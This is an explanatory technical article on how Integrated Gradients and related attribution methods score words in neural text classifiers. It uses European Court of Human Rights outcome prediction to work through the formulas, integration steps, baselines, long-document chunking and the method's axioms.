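# Validating Integrated Gradients and other token-level attribution methods for text classifiers, with legal prediction as the test case

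## Text classifiers, attribution scores and court-outcome prediction

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or court cases into those the applicant won and those the applicant lost. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, often with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a classifier gave a particular result. Researchers therefore developed token-level attribution methods, which score each word or word piece in the input for its part in the classifier's output. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlighting over the text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), one of the best-known of these methods.

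Highlighting is easy to produce but hard to check because no one has a list of the correct scores. In legal prediction, a lawyer can check whether each highlighted word points to a judicially relevant factor, meaning a fact or legal consideration that the applicable law allows a judge to weigh. But a classifier can also do well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no proper bearing on it, such as the name of a country that often loses. Whether attribution can distinguish relevant factors from shortcuts depends on what the scores measure.

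### From words to a logit

Most of the court classifiers that researchers have examined with attribution methods are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that encoder-only transformers such as BERT process each token using the words both before and after it, which suits tasks that require comprehension. GPT-4 and other text generators work from left to right.

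A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. Common words stay whole, while rare ones, such as many surnames, break into pieces. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT). The embeddings pass through a dozen layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so "released" has different vectors in "promptly released" and "never released". The last layer converts the result into one logit per class, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number.

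If v is the logit for "violation" and n the logit for "no violation", the probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e^(n − v)). The probability is 0.88 when v exceeds n by 2 and 0.98 when v exceeds n by 4, so doubling the lead adds only 0.10. Explaining the logit avoids this flattening. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, takes the logit as the quantity to explain when there are several classes. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote their definition for outputs between 0 and 1, as probabilities are. Explaining the logit can give different scores from explaining the probability for the same text.

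BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, but the court cases that Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* average about 4,300. They split each case into chunks and had the network combine them. Other researchers drop part of the text. Dropped words cannot affect the output, so a passage may be unhighlighted only because it was dropped.

A gradient measures how fast the logit would change if one input number changed very slightly while the others stayed fixed. For text, the input numbers are those in the embeddings. The vocabulary contains no word a small step from "police" towards "prison", but the network can compute a logit at any point between their embeddings. A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 × 768 = 15,360 gradient values for each logit, and backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes them all in one backward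 pass. In a linear model the gradient is the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere, whereas in a neural network it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. It can be close to zero there even if the logit is far above its level for an empty text.

### Dividing one output among the words

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to a single output relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that should carry no information. In text, the features are the individual numbers in each token's embedding, and the analyst usually adds up a token's 768 attributions to get one score.

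The simplest gradient method, gradient-times-input, multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and sums the products. If a toy embedding has the values 0.5 and −1.0, with gradients 2 and 0.3, the token's score is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. IG replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Occlusion removes or masks a token and records how far the logit falls, without using gradients. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the text with random words missing, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses its coefficients as the scores. As Palikhe and colleagues note, these coefficients need not add up to the classifier's actual output. Some researchers instead read the attention weights, the proportions in which the network blends tokens, as if they were importance scores.

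Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that when Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. For example, a classifier might output "violation" whenever a text contains "beaten" or "tortured". In a text with both words, occlusion gives each a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other, which is enough to keep the logit high. A method that divides the output among the words present may assign half of the output to each. Both results are valid, but the zero scores do not mean that the model ignores these words.

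### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that researchers often conflated the two, and illustrated the danger with a legal example. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it misleads the judge on a matter with legal consequences, and the judge has no reason to suspect it.

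Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their performance would improve, although the highlighting had no connection with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so someone will find an input on which any given method goes wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

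On real cases, a method can score well on faithfulness but poorly on plausibility. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, to classify human rights judgments. They then extracted rationales, which are sets of words that a method marks as the grounds for an outcome. One extraction method scored far above random selection on two standard measures of faithfulness, yet a legal expert found that in seven cases out of ten its rationales neither supported the outcome nor sufficed to establish it. The expert's judgment is evidence about plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on grounds that no lawyer would accept or the method extracted the wrong fragments.

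Every empirical test of IG that Sundararajan and colleagues could think of left it unclear whether a strange result came from the perturbed data, the model or the attribution method. A common test for image classifiers alters the pixels with the highest scores and checks that the output drops. But the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also assigned some attribution to the leaf, which may be correct, since the leaf is a clue to the butterfly. Text has the same problem. If an analyst deletes "not" from a sentence about a prisoner's medical care, the sentence states a different fact, and the new logit is the model's response to that fact.

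### The European Court of Human Rights as a prediction task

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Much of the work on court prediction uses its judgments, which are public, follow a fairly regular layout and end in findings that a researcher can code as "violation" or "no violation".

An applicant's application alleges breaches of particular articles, such as Article 6 on fair trial or Article 8 on private and family life. The Court rejects most applications as inadmissible. In 2020 it dismissed 37,289 this way and ruled on 1,901 in full judgments, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues. The Court sends, or "communicates", some applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the facts and a list of questions.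 The government replies, and judges, often a Chamber of seven, examine the merits. The published judgment sets out the procedure, the facts, the law with the Court's reasoning, and the finding.

In legal outcome prediction on this court, researchers usually give a classifier the facts section and train it to output the finding. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, worked with four versions of the task:

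- Task J: did the Court find a violation of any article?
- Task B: which articles did the applicant allege?
- Task A: which articles did the Court find violated?
- Task A|B: which articles did the Court find violated, given the allegations?

The task version affects what a high score can mean. The word "wiretap" indicates that a case is about privacy, so it should count heavily in Task B, but it does not show whether the state acted lawfully. Santosh and colleagues regard Task B as close to topic classification, and they designed Task A|B so that recognising the topic would help a model less.

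Santosh and colleagues point out that court staff draft the facts section used as input over the course of the proceedings, and finalise it only once the outcome is settled. According to the blog Strasbourg Observers (2015), lawyers in the Registry, the Court's permanent staff, prepare cases and often draft the judgments on instructions from the judge rapporteur, who is in charge of the file. The drafters therefore choose facts with a legal analysis in mind and may leave out those that turned out not to matter.

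Medvedeva and colleagues therefore distinguish classifying, where the input dates from after the decision, from forecasting, where it existed before. Forecasting is possible in Strasbourg because the Court publishes communicated cases, often years before the judgment. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website of the same name that uses them to predict pending cases. To measure the difference between classifying and forecasting, Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on documents from before and after the decision in the same cases, always testing on a later year than the training data. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that weights short word sequences, and another was H-BERT, which applies BERT to the facts one by one and combines the results. The table gives the models' macro F-scores. An F-score measures how precisely and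 how completely a model assigned a label, and the macro F-score is the average over the two labels. A perfect model scores 1.

| Year of the test judgments | SVM, classifying | SVM, forecasting | H-BERT, classifying | H-BERT, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
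| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Classifying was much easier except in 2020, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain that exception. The SVM did about as well when they trimmed the judgments' facts sections to the length of the communicated summaries, so the greater length of those sections does not account for the difference. They infer that the final ruling affects how the facts are worded. But a judgment also draws on both parties, whereas a communicated case gives only the applicant's side. That fuller record would help a model even if its drafters did not know the result, so the gap does not measure hindsight alone.

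In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12 that clearly used data from before the judgment, 7 of them with text as input. Researchers still use later data with newer models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts from published judgments, which they acknowledge are the facts as the Court saw them after hearing both parties.

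The labels can also be misleading. Namazov and colleagues checked a dataset that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019 and that others have reused. Of 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", the Court had examined the merits and found no violation in only 652. Most of the others were inadmissible applications. A model trained on these labels partly learns to recognise inadmissibility, so a perfectly faithful attribution would highlight signs of inadmissibility.

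### Claims about the method, the model and the court

Suppose that IG gives "handcuffed" a high score in a case that the classifier labels "violation". The narrowest conclusion is that the score correctly describes what the network computed for this text. This is a claim about the attribution method, so it can be assessed using the method's mathematical properties and experiments with deleted words or with models whose workings are known, but not using legal knowledge. The claim can be true even if the classifier relies entirely on shortcuts.

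One text cannot show that the model relies on the use of force as a factor in such cases, because "handcuffed" may stand in for something else, such as a type of complaint that usually succeeds. That broader claim needs evidence from many cases and from changes to the input, such as a counterfactual swap, in which the analyst changes one attribute, holds the rest fixed and records the new output. For example, *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a study of criminal court records, combines IG with swaps and with experiments that remove parts of the input, and concludes that its model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographic attributes.

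Accuracy cannot replace such evidence. In the experiment by Raina and colleagues, answering "violation" every time would have been right in 77 per cent of the 22 cases. GPT-5.4 matched that figure under two of three sets of instructions and got one more case right under the third. Law students rated its legal analysis most thorough when it followed instructions written by an expert, but its accuracy under those instructions was only 77 per cent.

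The claim about the court is that the judges found a violation because of the handcuffing. Medvedeva and colleagues hope for findings like this when they suggest that classifying judgments could help identify the factors and arguments important to the court. But the classifier was given only a text, not the deliberations. The drafters of that text may have mentioned the handcuffs because the Court's reasoning depended on them, or because such details are routine in complaints against the police. A high attribution score is compatible with both explanations. The Court's published reasoning is more direct evidence of why the judges found a violation.

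"The court" may not be a single decision-maker, because a case can go from a Chamber to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which may rule differently. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) tested how much the choice between them matters. They scored models by the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Chamber decisions averaged 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber decisions averaged 0 and 19 on the same two test sets. The Grand Chamber test set had just 34 cases, and scores on it varied widely between training runs, so the figures are weak evidence of a real difference between the two bodies. They are still a reason to check which body's decisions a model was trained on before treating its highlighted words as evidence of how the Court decides.

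## How Integrated Gradients is computed for a text

IG averages gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Let F be the output to be explained, such as the logit for "violation". For the input number with index i, Sundararajan and colleagues define

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂F/∂x_i is the gradient for x_i at each point on the way. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance that x_i travels. In practice, software approximates the integral by taking gradients at m evenly spaced points:

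IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

### An example worked by hand

Let F = x₁ × x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so that F rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both variables equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. Both gradients therefore equal α, and their average is 1/2. IG gives each variable a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to the change in F.

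Gradient-times-input uses only the gradients at (1, 1), so it gives each input a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, although F changed by 1. Each gradient measures the effect of one input while the other is fully present, so the method counts their joint effect twice.

The sum over m steps approximates the exact answer. With 10 steps, the average gradient is (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0)/10 = 0.55 and the total is 1.10, which is 10 per cent too high. With 100 steps, the average gradient is 0.505 and the total is 1.01, which is 1 per cent too high. With one step, the total is 2, the same as for gradient-times-input, because gradient-times-input is IG with a single step when the baseline is zero.

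The sum overshoots because it takes each gradient at the right-hand end of its interval, where the slope in this example is steepest. Left-hand ends would give 0.45 with 10 steps, and midpoints would give exactly 0.5. The Alibi library offers all three rules, along with the trapezoid rule and Gauss-Legendre integration, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them. Captum, another attribution library, uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps by default, according to the *Integrated Gradients* page of its manual. A paper that reports "50 steps" without naming the rule therefore omits a detail readers need to reproduce its scores.

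### From a sentence to word scores

Take the sentence "The applicant was handcuffed", and suppose that the tokenizer splits the last word into "hand", "cuff" and "ed". BERT adds a start marker, whose final vector the classifier reads, and an end marker. The input then has eight tokens, or 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers. A run has eight steps:

1. Embed the tokens. A tokenizer identifies each token by its number in the vocabulary, and these numbers are useless for drawing a line: halfway between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 lies token 3,000, an unrelated word. For this reason Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on film reviews, applies IG to the embeddings.
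2. Build a baseline of the same shape, for example with zeros in place of the six word-piece vectors and the two markers copied unchanged from the input.
3. Interpolate. With 50 steps the analyst creates 50 versions of the 6,144 numbers. At step 25, every word-piece vector has half its real length.
4. Run the model forwards and backwards on each version to get the gradients, and average them over the 50 versions.
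5. Multiply each average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. The markers have a difference of zero, so they score exactly zero.
6. Add up the 768 products for each token.
7. Merge the word pieces, using their character positions in the original text to find which pieces belong to the same word.
8. Compare the total with the change in the logit.

Suppose that the logit is −0.6 at the baseline and 2.4 for the sentence, a change of 3.0. The scores might be 0.1 for "the", 0.3 for "applicant", −0.1 for "was", and 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 for the pieces of "handcuffed". Summing the pieces gives "handcuffed" a score of 2.6. The total for the sentence is 2.9, which is 3.3 per cent less than the change in the logit. Averaging the pieces instead lowers the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. Here, "handcuffed" would score only 0.87 and the total would fall to 1.17.

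Aghababaei's master's thesis, *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers*, gives code for a run of this kind. The model scores texts for agency, meaning language about pursuing goals. It is a version of RoBERTa, a transformer with BERT's design and an improved training procedure. At 50 steps, IG took about 0.45 seconds per tweet of a few words, roughly ten times as long as two other attribution methods.

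### Checking the total

With exact integration, IG scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which the next section explains. Any gap between the computed total and F(x) − F(x′) therefore comes from approximating the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of this difference, and they advised developers to check the total and add steps if necessary. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. In the example worked by hand, the right-endpoint rule's error falls to 5 per cent at exactly 20 steps.

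These figures predate BERT. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) reports the error for two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, on 100 texts from each of three datasets. For the larger BERT on short news articles, the error was within 5 per cent for more than 60 texts by 100 steps and for 98 by 1,000. The other combinations of model and dataset were similar, with 95 to 100 texts within 5 per cent by 1,000 steps. But a few texts had very large errors, some still above 700 per cent at 5,000 steps.

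Makino and colleagues trace the failures to gradients that are near zero along most of the line and very large in a short stretch. If the stretch lies around α = 0.15, a run with 10 steps takes gradients at 0.1 and 0.2 and misses it. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870, because only the finer grid captured the stretch. The errors fell on particular words instead of scaling all the scores equally, so they changed the highlighting.

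Makino and colleagues recommend raising the number of steps for each text, for instance by doubling it, until the error falls below a chosen limit. They also found that the error can rise again as steps increase, so a single result within a 5 per cent limit may be luck. It is safer to double the steps once more and check whether both the total and the word scores hold. The percentage error can also mislead when the input and the baseline have nearly the same logit. An error of 0.1 is 3 per cent of a change of 3.0, but 100 per cent of a change of 0.1. Gauss-Legendre's advantage depends on gradients that vary smoothly. It would be exact for x₁ × x₂, but it did consistently worse than evenly spaced steps in Makino and colleagues' tests.

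Other researchers have set the number of steps by model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The final choice was 500 for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, whose error shrank more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) varies the number within one calculation, which compares a prompt with 128 reference inputs. It uses 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation therefore takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every reference had 2,048 points.

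Tests that delete or keep the highest-scoring words are a poor substitute for this check. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, the article that accompanies the thesis, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) got almost identical results on such tests with 50, 100 and 300 steps, although the error in the total differed. They chose 300 steps because the error improved little beyond that. The tests use only the order of the words, which can stabilize with fewer steps than the scores need. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a system that uses IG to detect maliciously altered texts. The system's ranking of the altered words stopped improving after 25 steps, while its detection of altered texts improved up to 100. An analyst who needs only the top few words can often use fewer steps than one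 who wants to report that a word contributed 2.6 of a change of 3.0.

A correct total does not guarantee correct word scores, since one word's score may be 0.5 too high and another's 0.5 too low. The total can also match by construction. The method in *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a prediction among a network's layers, assigns each step the change in output observed across it. These changes add up exactly even with one step, so a matching total no longer shows that the steps were fine enough. Aghababaei's display code adds the same amount to every word until the scores sum to the model's output, then removes scores whose sign conflicts with the overall prediction. This makes the picture easier to read, but the total has to be checked before any such correction. Captum returns the error in the total only if the user asks for it.

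### Choices that papers often leave unreported

Two analysts who use the same classifier, baseline and number of steps can still rank the words differently if one explains the logit and the other explains the probability. Suppose the logit rises from 0 to 5 along the line from the baseline to the text. "Beaten" accounts for the rise from 0 to 2 in the first half, and "detained" for the rise from 2 to 5 in the second. The logit scores are 2 for "beaten" and 3 for "detained", so "detained" ranks first. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.99, so the probability scores are 0.38 for "beaten" and 0.11 for "detained", and "beaten" ranks first.

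Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much it matters whether a method explains the logit or the probability. They planted an artificial token that determined the label in some training texts, and counted how often each method ranked that token first. For BERT, with mask tokens as the baseline and 100 steps, IG ranked it first in 71 per cent of short film reviews when explaining the logit and 48 per cent when explaining the probability. On Wikipedia comments, the figures were 69 and 27 per cent. The choice made little difference to methods that use the gradient at only one point. With two classes, switching from the logit difference to the probability multiplies every gradient at that point by the same positive number, so the order stays the same. IG adds up gradients from many points, each with a different multiplier, so the order can change.

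The Xplique manual *Integrated Gradients* recommends explaining the output of the layer before the softmax, the operation that turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, an analyst can explain either the "violation" logit alone or that logit minus the "no violation" logit. A word that raises both logits by 2 doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but it scores 2 when the analyst explains the single logit and 0 when they explain the difference.

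The method used to reduce 768 numbers to one score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a toy model with three numbers per token gives "police" the attributions 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and "injured" 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The signed sums are 0.2 and 0.4, so "injured" ranks higher. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.79 for "police" and 0.24 for "injured", which reverses the order. The norm includes the size of attributions that cancel in the sum, but it loses the direction of the effect and no longer adds up to the change in the logit. It may still be useful for finding words. When Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens by plain gradients in BERT, the L2 norm put the planted token first in 99 per cent of short reviews and the mean in only 41 per cent. Those gradients were not multiplied by the input, so the result does not show that the norm is better for IG.

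Captum also lets the user omit the multiplication by x_i − x′_i. The scores then measure average sensitivity to each input number, so a token whose embedding barely differs from the baseline can still score highly. An example from TextAttack, a toolkit for testing text classifiers, keeps the multiplication and the signed sum but divides all the scores by their norm. This preserves the order of the tokens within a text, but a score of 0.4 in one case can no longer be compared with 0.4 in another.

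#### Special tokens and position embeddings

The TextAttack example uses 10 steps and fills the whole baseline with token number 0, which is BERT's padding token. The start and end markers therefore change along the line from the baseline to the text, and can receive part of the total attribution. If the total change were 3.0 and the start marker received 2.0 of it, leaving that marker out of the display would leave only 1.0 shared among the visible words. Copying the markers into the baseline, as Aghababaei and colleagues did, gives them a score of zero. It also changes the scores of ordinary words, because the different markers affect those words' gradients.

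Before its first layer, BERT adds three vectors for each token: one for the word, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. It then applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the resulting vector and divides by its standard deviation. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* shows how to compute attributions for the combined embeddings or for each part separately. Shrinking only the word vector leaves the position vector unchanged, but if the analyst shrinks the whole sum, a token's attribution can reflect its position as well as the word itself.

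Shrinking the whole sum to zero also causes a problem with LayerNorm, which turns the vectors (3, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (0.03, 0.01) all into (1, −1). The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input all along the line, except very close to zero, where LayerNorm's output drops to (0, 0). LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, and this constant determines how sudden the drop is. If it is 10⁻¹² and the standard deviation of the full vector is 1, almost all the change happens in the first hundred-thousandth of the line, which a run with 300 steps does not sample.

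Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved in general that for LayerNorm with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the IG sum tends to zero as c, the constant LayerNorm adds to the variance, tends to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) contains a related result for gradient-times-input, whose total is multiplied by c/(c + variance) when it passes through LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and c = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total remains.

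This probably explains a result in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues. On BERT, IG with a zero baseline scored exactly the same as gradient-times-input in all nine combinations of dataset and planted shortcut, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. If the later layers receive the same vectors at every step, the gradients differ only in size, and averaging them does not change how the tokens are ranked. Aghababaei's code zeroes only the word vectors, and RoBERTa then adds the position vectors at full strength, so LayerNorm does not receive just a scaled copy of its input. That may be why a zero baseline and 300 steps gave small errors there. "A zero baseline" in a paper can therefore refer to either of these calculations.

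#### The layer

Analysts can also apply IG to vectors deeper in the network. *LIG* (2026), for example, uses it to trace how information flows between tokens within each of BERT's 12 layers, typically with 32 steps. Attention has already mixed the tokens by then, so in "never released", the vector at the position of "released" may carry part of the effect of "never". A high score there belongs to the position, so an analyst who colours the word "released" may be crediting the wrong word.

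### Documents longer than the model's window

Cases in the data of Namazov and colleagues average 4,300 tokens. A case of that length is split into nine BERT chunks. The first eight each hold 510 tokens of text plus the two markers, and the last holds the remaining 220 tokens of text. The meaning of a word's score then depends on how the classifier combines the chunks.

If the classifier averages nine chunk logits, a word's score for the case is one-ninth of its score for the chunk. The short last chunk counts as much as a full one, so its words have more influence on average. If the classifier takes the highest chunk logit, only the chunk with that logit contributes to the scores at each point on the line from baseline to input. A passage in another chunk may score zero even if it is almost as strong. When chunks overlap, the analyst has to add the scores of both copies of any repeated word.

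A hierarchical model turns each chunk or paragraph into a vector and feeds these vectors to a second network, which produces the logit. IG can run through both levels, moving all the words in the case away from the baseline together. For a case of 4,300 tokens split into nine chunks, each step produces 3.3 million gradient values, and 300 steps require 2,700 passes through BERT.

To save memory, an analyst might run IG on one chunk at a time and keep the others at their real values, but the scores may then not add up to the change in the model's output F for the whole case. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ stands for a chunk that describes an injury and x₂ for one that says the police caused it. With x₂ fixed at 1, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises F by 1, so the first chunk scores 1. The second also scores 1 in its own run. Each score matches the change in F in its own run, but the two add up to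 2, while F rises by only 1 when both chunks go from 0 to 1. To catch this, the analyst has to compare the total over all chunks with the change in F for the whole case.

Another shortcut is to apply IG directly to the chunk vectors that enter the second network. This takes little compute, but it gives one score per chunk and none for individual words. The chunk scores also may not equal the sums of the word scores, because the line from baseline to input runs through a different space. Aghababaei and colleagues avoided long inputs by splitting film reviews and personal stories into sentences and scoring each sentence separately. For a court classifier, that would explain the logits of isolated sentences but miss any effect of reading "he was released the next day" after a paragraph about an unlawful arrest.

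Lawyers usually cite paragraphs, so an analyst may want one score for each. Summing a paragraph's token scores gives the amount of the change in the logit attributed to that paragraph, and the paragraph scores still add up to the same total. But sums favor long paragraphs. A procedural history of 200 tokens that score 0.01 each totals 2.0, so it ranks above a 20-token account of a beating that scores 0.05 per token and totals 1.0. Using the mean reverses this ranking but favors short paragraphs, because one high-scoring word can put a very short paragraph at the top.

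Summing can also hide strong effects. A paragraph with scores of +3 and −3 totals zero, as does one whose tokens all score zero. Summing absolute values would distinguish the two, but it worsens the length bias because small errors then accumulate with every token. Even with signed scores, independent errors of equal size make the total of a 200-token paragraph about three times as noisy as that of a 20-token one. One remedy is to compare each paragraph's total with the totals of random runs of tokens of the same length from the same case.

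Length also affects comparisons between cases, because the output at the baseline can change with the number of tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues found that padding and average-embedding baselines gave high outputs for long texts, while the output of a zero baseline stayed closer to zero over most lengths. If two cases both have a logit of 3, but their baselines have logits of 0 and 1, the scores add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. A paragraph that scores 1.0 then accounts for a third of the change in the first case and half in the second.

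## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Even an exact calculation of IG gives no reason to prefer it to another way of dividing the output. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of no experiment that could settle the choice, so they argued from axioms, meaning properties that any good method should have. Let A_i(x, x′, F) be the score that a method A gives to input number i, relative to the baseline x′. The axioms are:

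- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ only in number i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(x, x′, F) ≠ 0. An input that changed the output on its own must get some credit.
- Sensitivity (b), or the dummy axiom: if F does not depend on x_i at all, then A_i(x, x′, F) = 0.
- Implementation invariance: if F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G). Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their layers differ.
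- Completeness: Σ_i A_i(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G) for any numbers a and b.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping the values of x_i and x_j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i = A_j.

### Saturation and the proof of completeness

The argument against using only the gradient at the input is that it can violate sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input and the gradient-times-input score are both 0. IG averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 1/2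 by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1. A court classifier may behave like this if its logit levels off after a few descriptions of violence. Each description would then have a small gradient at the full text, even though together they raised the logit.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

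g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores, so that sum equals F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof requires F to be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The function max(x₁, x₂) also causes a problem because it has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, which is true of every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose rate of change is bounded, provided that they are differentiable at almost every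 point on the line from the baseline to the input. BERT's layers are smooth, so a BERT classifier normally qualifies. It might not if it takes the highest of several chunk logits and two chunks tie along part of that line.

For IG, completeness implies sensitivity (a). If only one input number differs from the baseline, the others are at zero distance from it and score zero, so the one that differs receives the whole change in the output. Completeness alone does not ensure this, because a useless method that assigned the whole change to the first word of every text would also be complete.

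Because IG satisfies linearity, its scores for the difference between the "violation" and "no violation" logits equal the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other, so an analyst who has both sets need not run IG again. Scores for probabilities cannot be derived this way, because probabilities are not a linear function of the logits. Symmetry preservation matters less here, because two numbers in a BERT embedding are almost never interchangeable.

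IG satisfies implementation invariance because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards layer by layer, violate it because they replace gradients with differences between the input and the baseline, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every input, which is a much stricter condition than equal accuracy. Equally accurate networks can compute different functions, and faithful attributions should then differ too. Two court classifiers with the same F-score may therefore highlight different words without any fault in IG. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of models that classify heart traces, models trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average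 correlation of only 0.52. The study treats this as a problem under the axiom, although the models may have computed different functions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on them to different degrees. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Averaging scores over many models makes the ranking more stable, but leaves correlated features tied. The average also describes the group of models, so it cannot show what one deployed classifier does.

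### Paths, Shapley values and a choice the axioms do not make

IG belongs to a larger family, the path methods. A path method follows some curve γ from the baseline to the input and multiplies each gradient by the movement of its input:

A_i(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × γ_i′(α) dα

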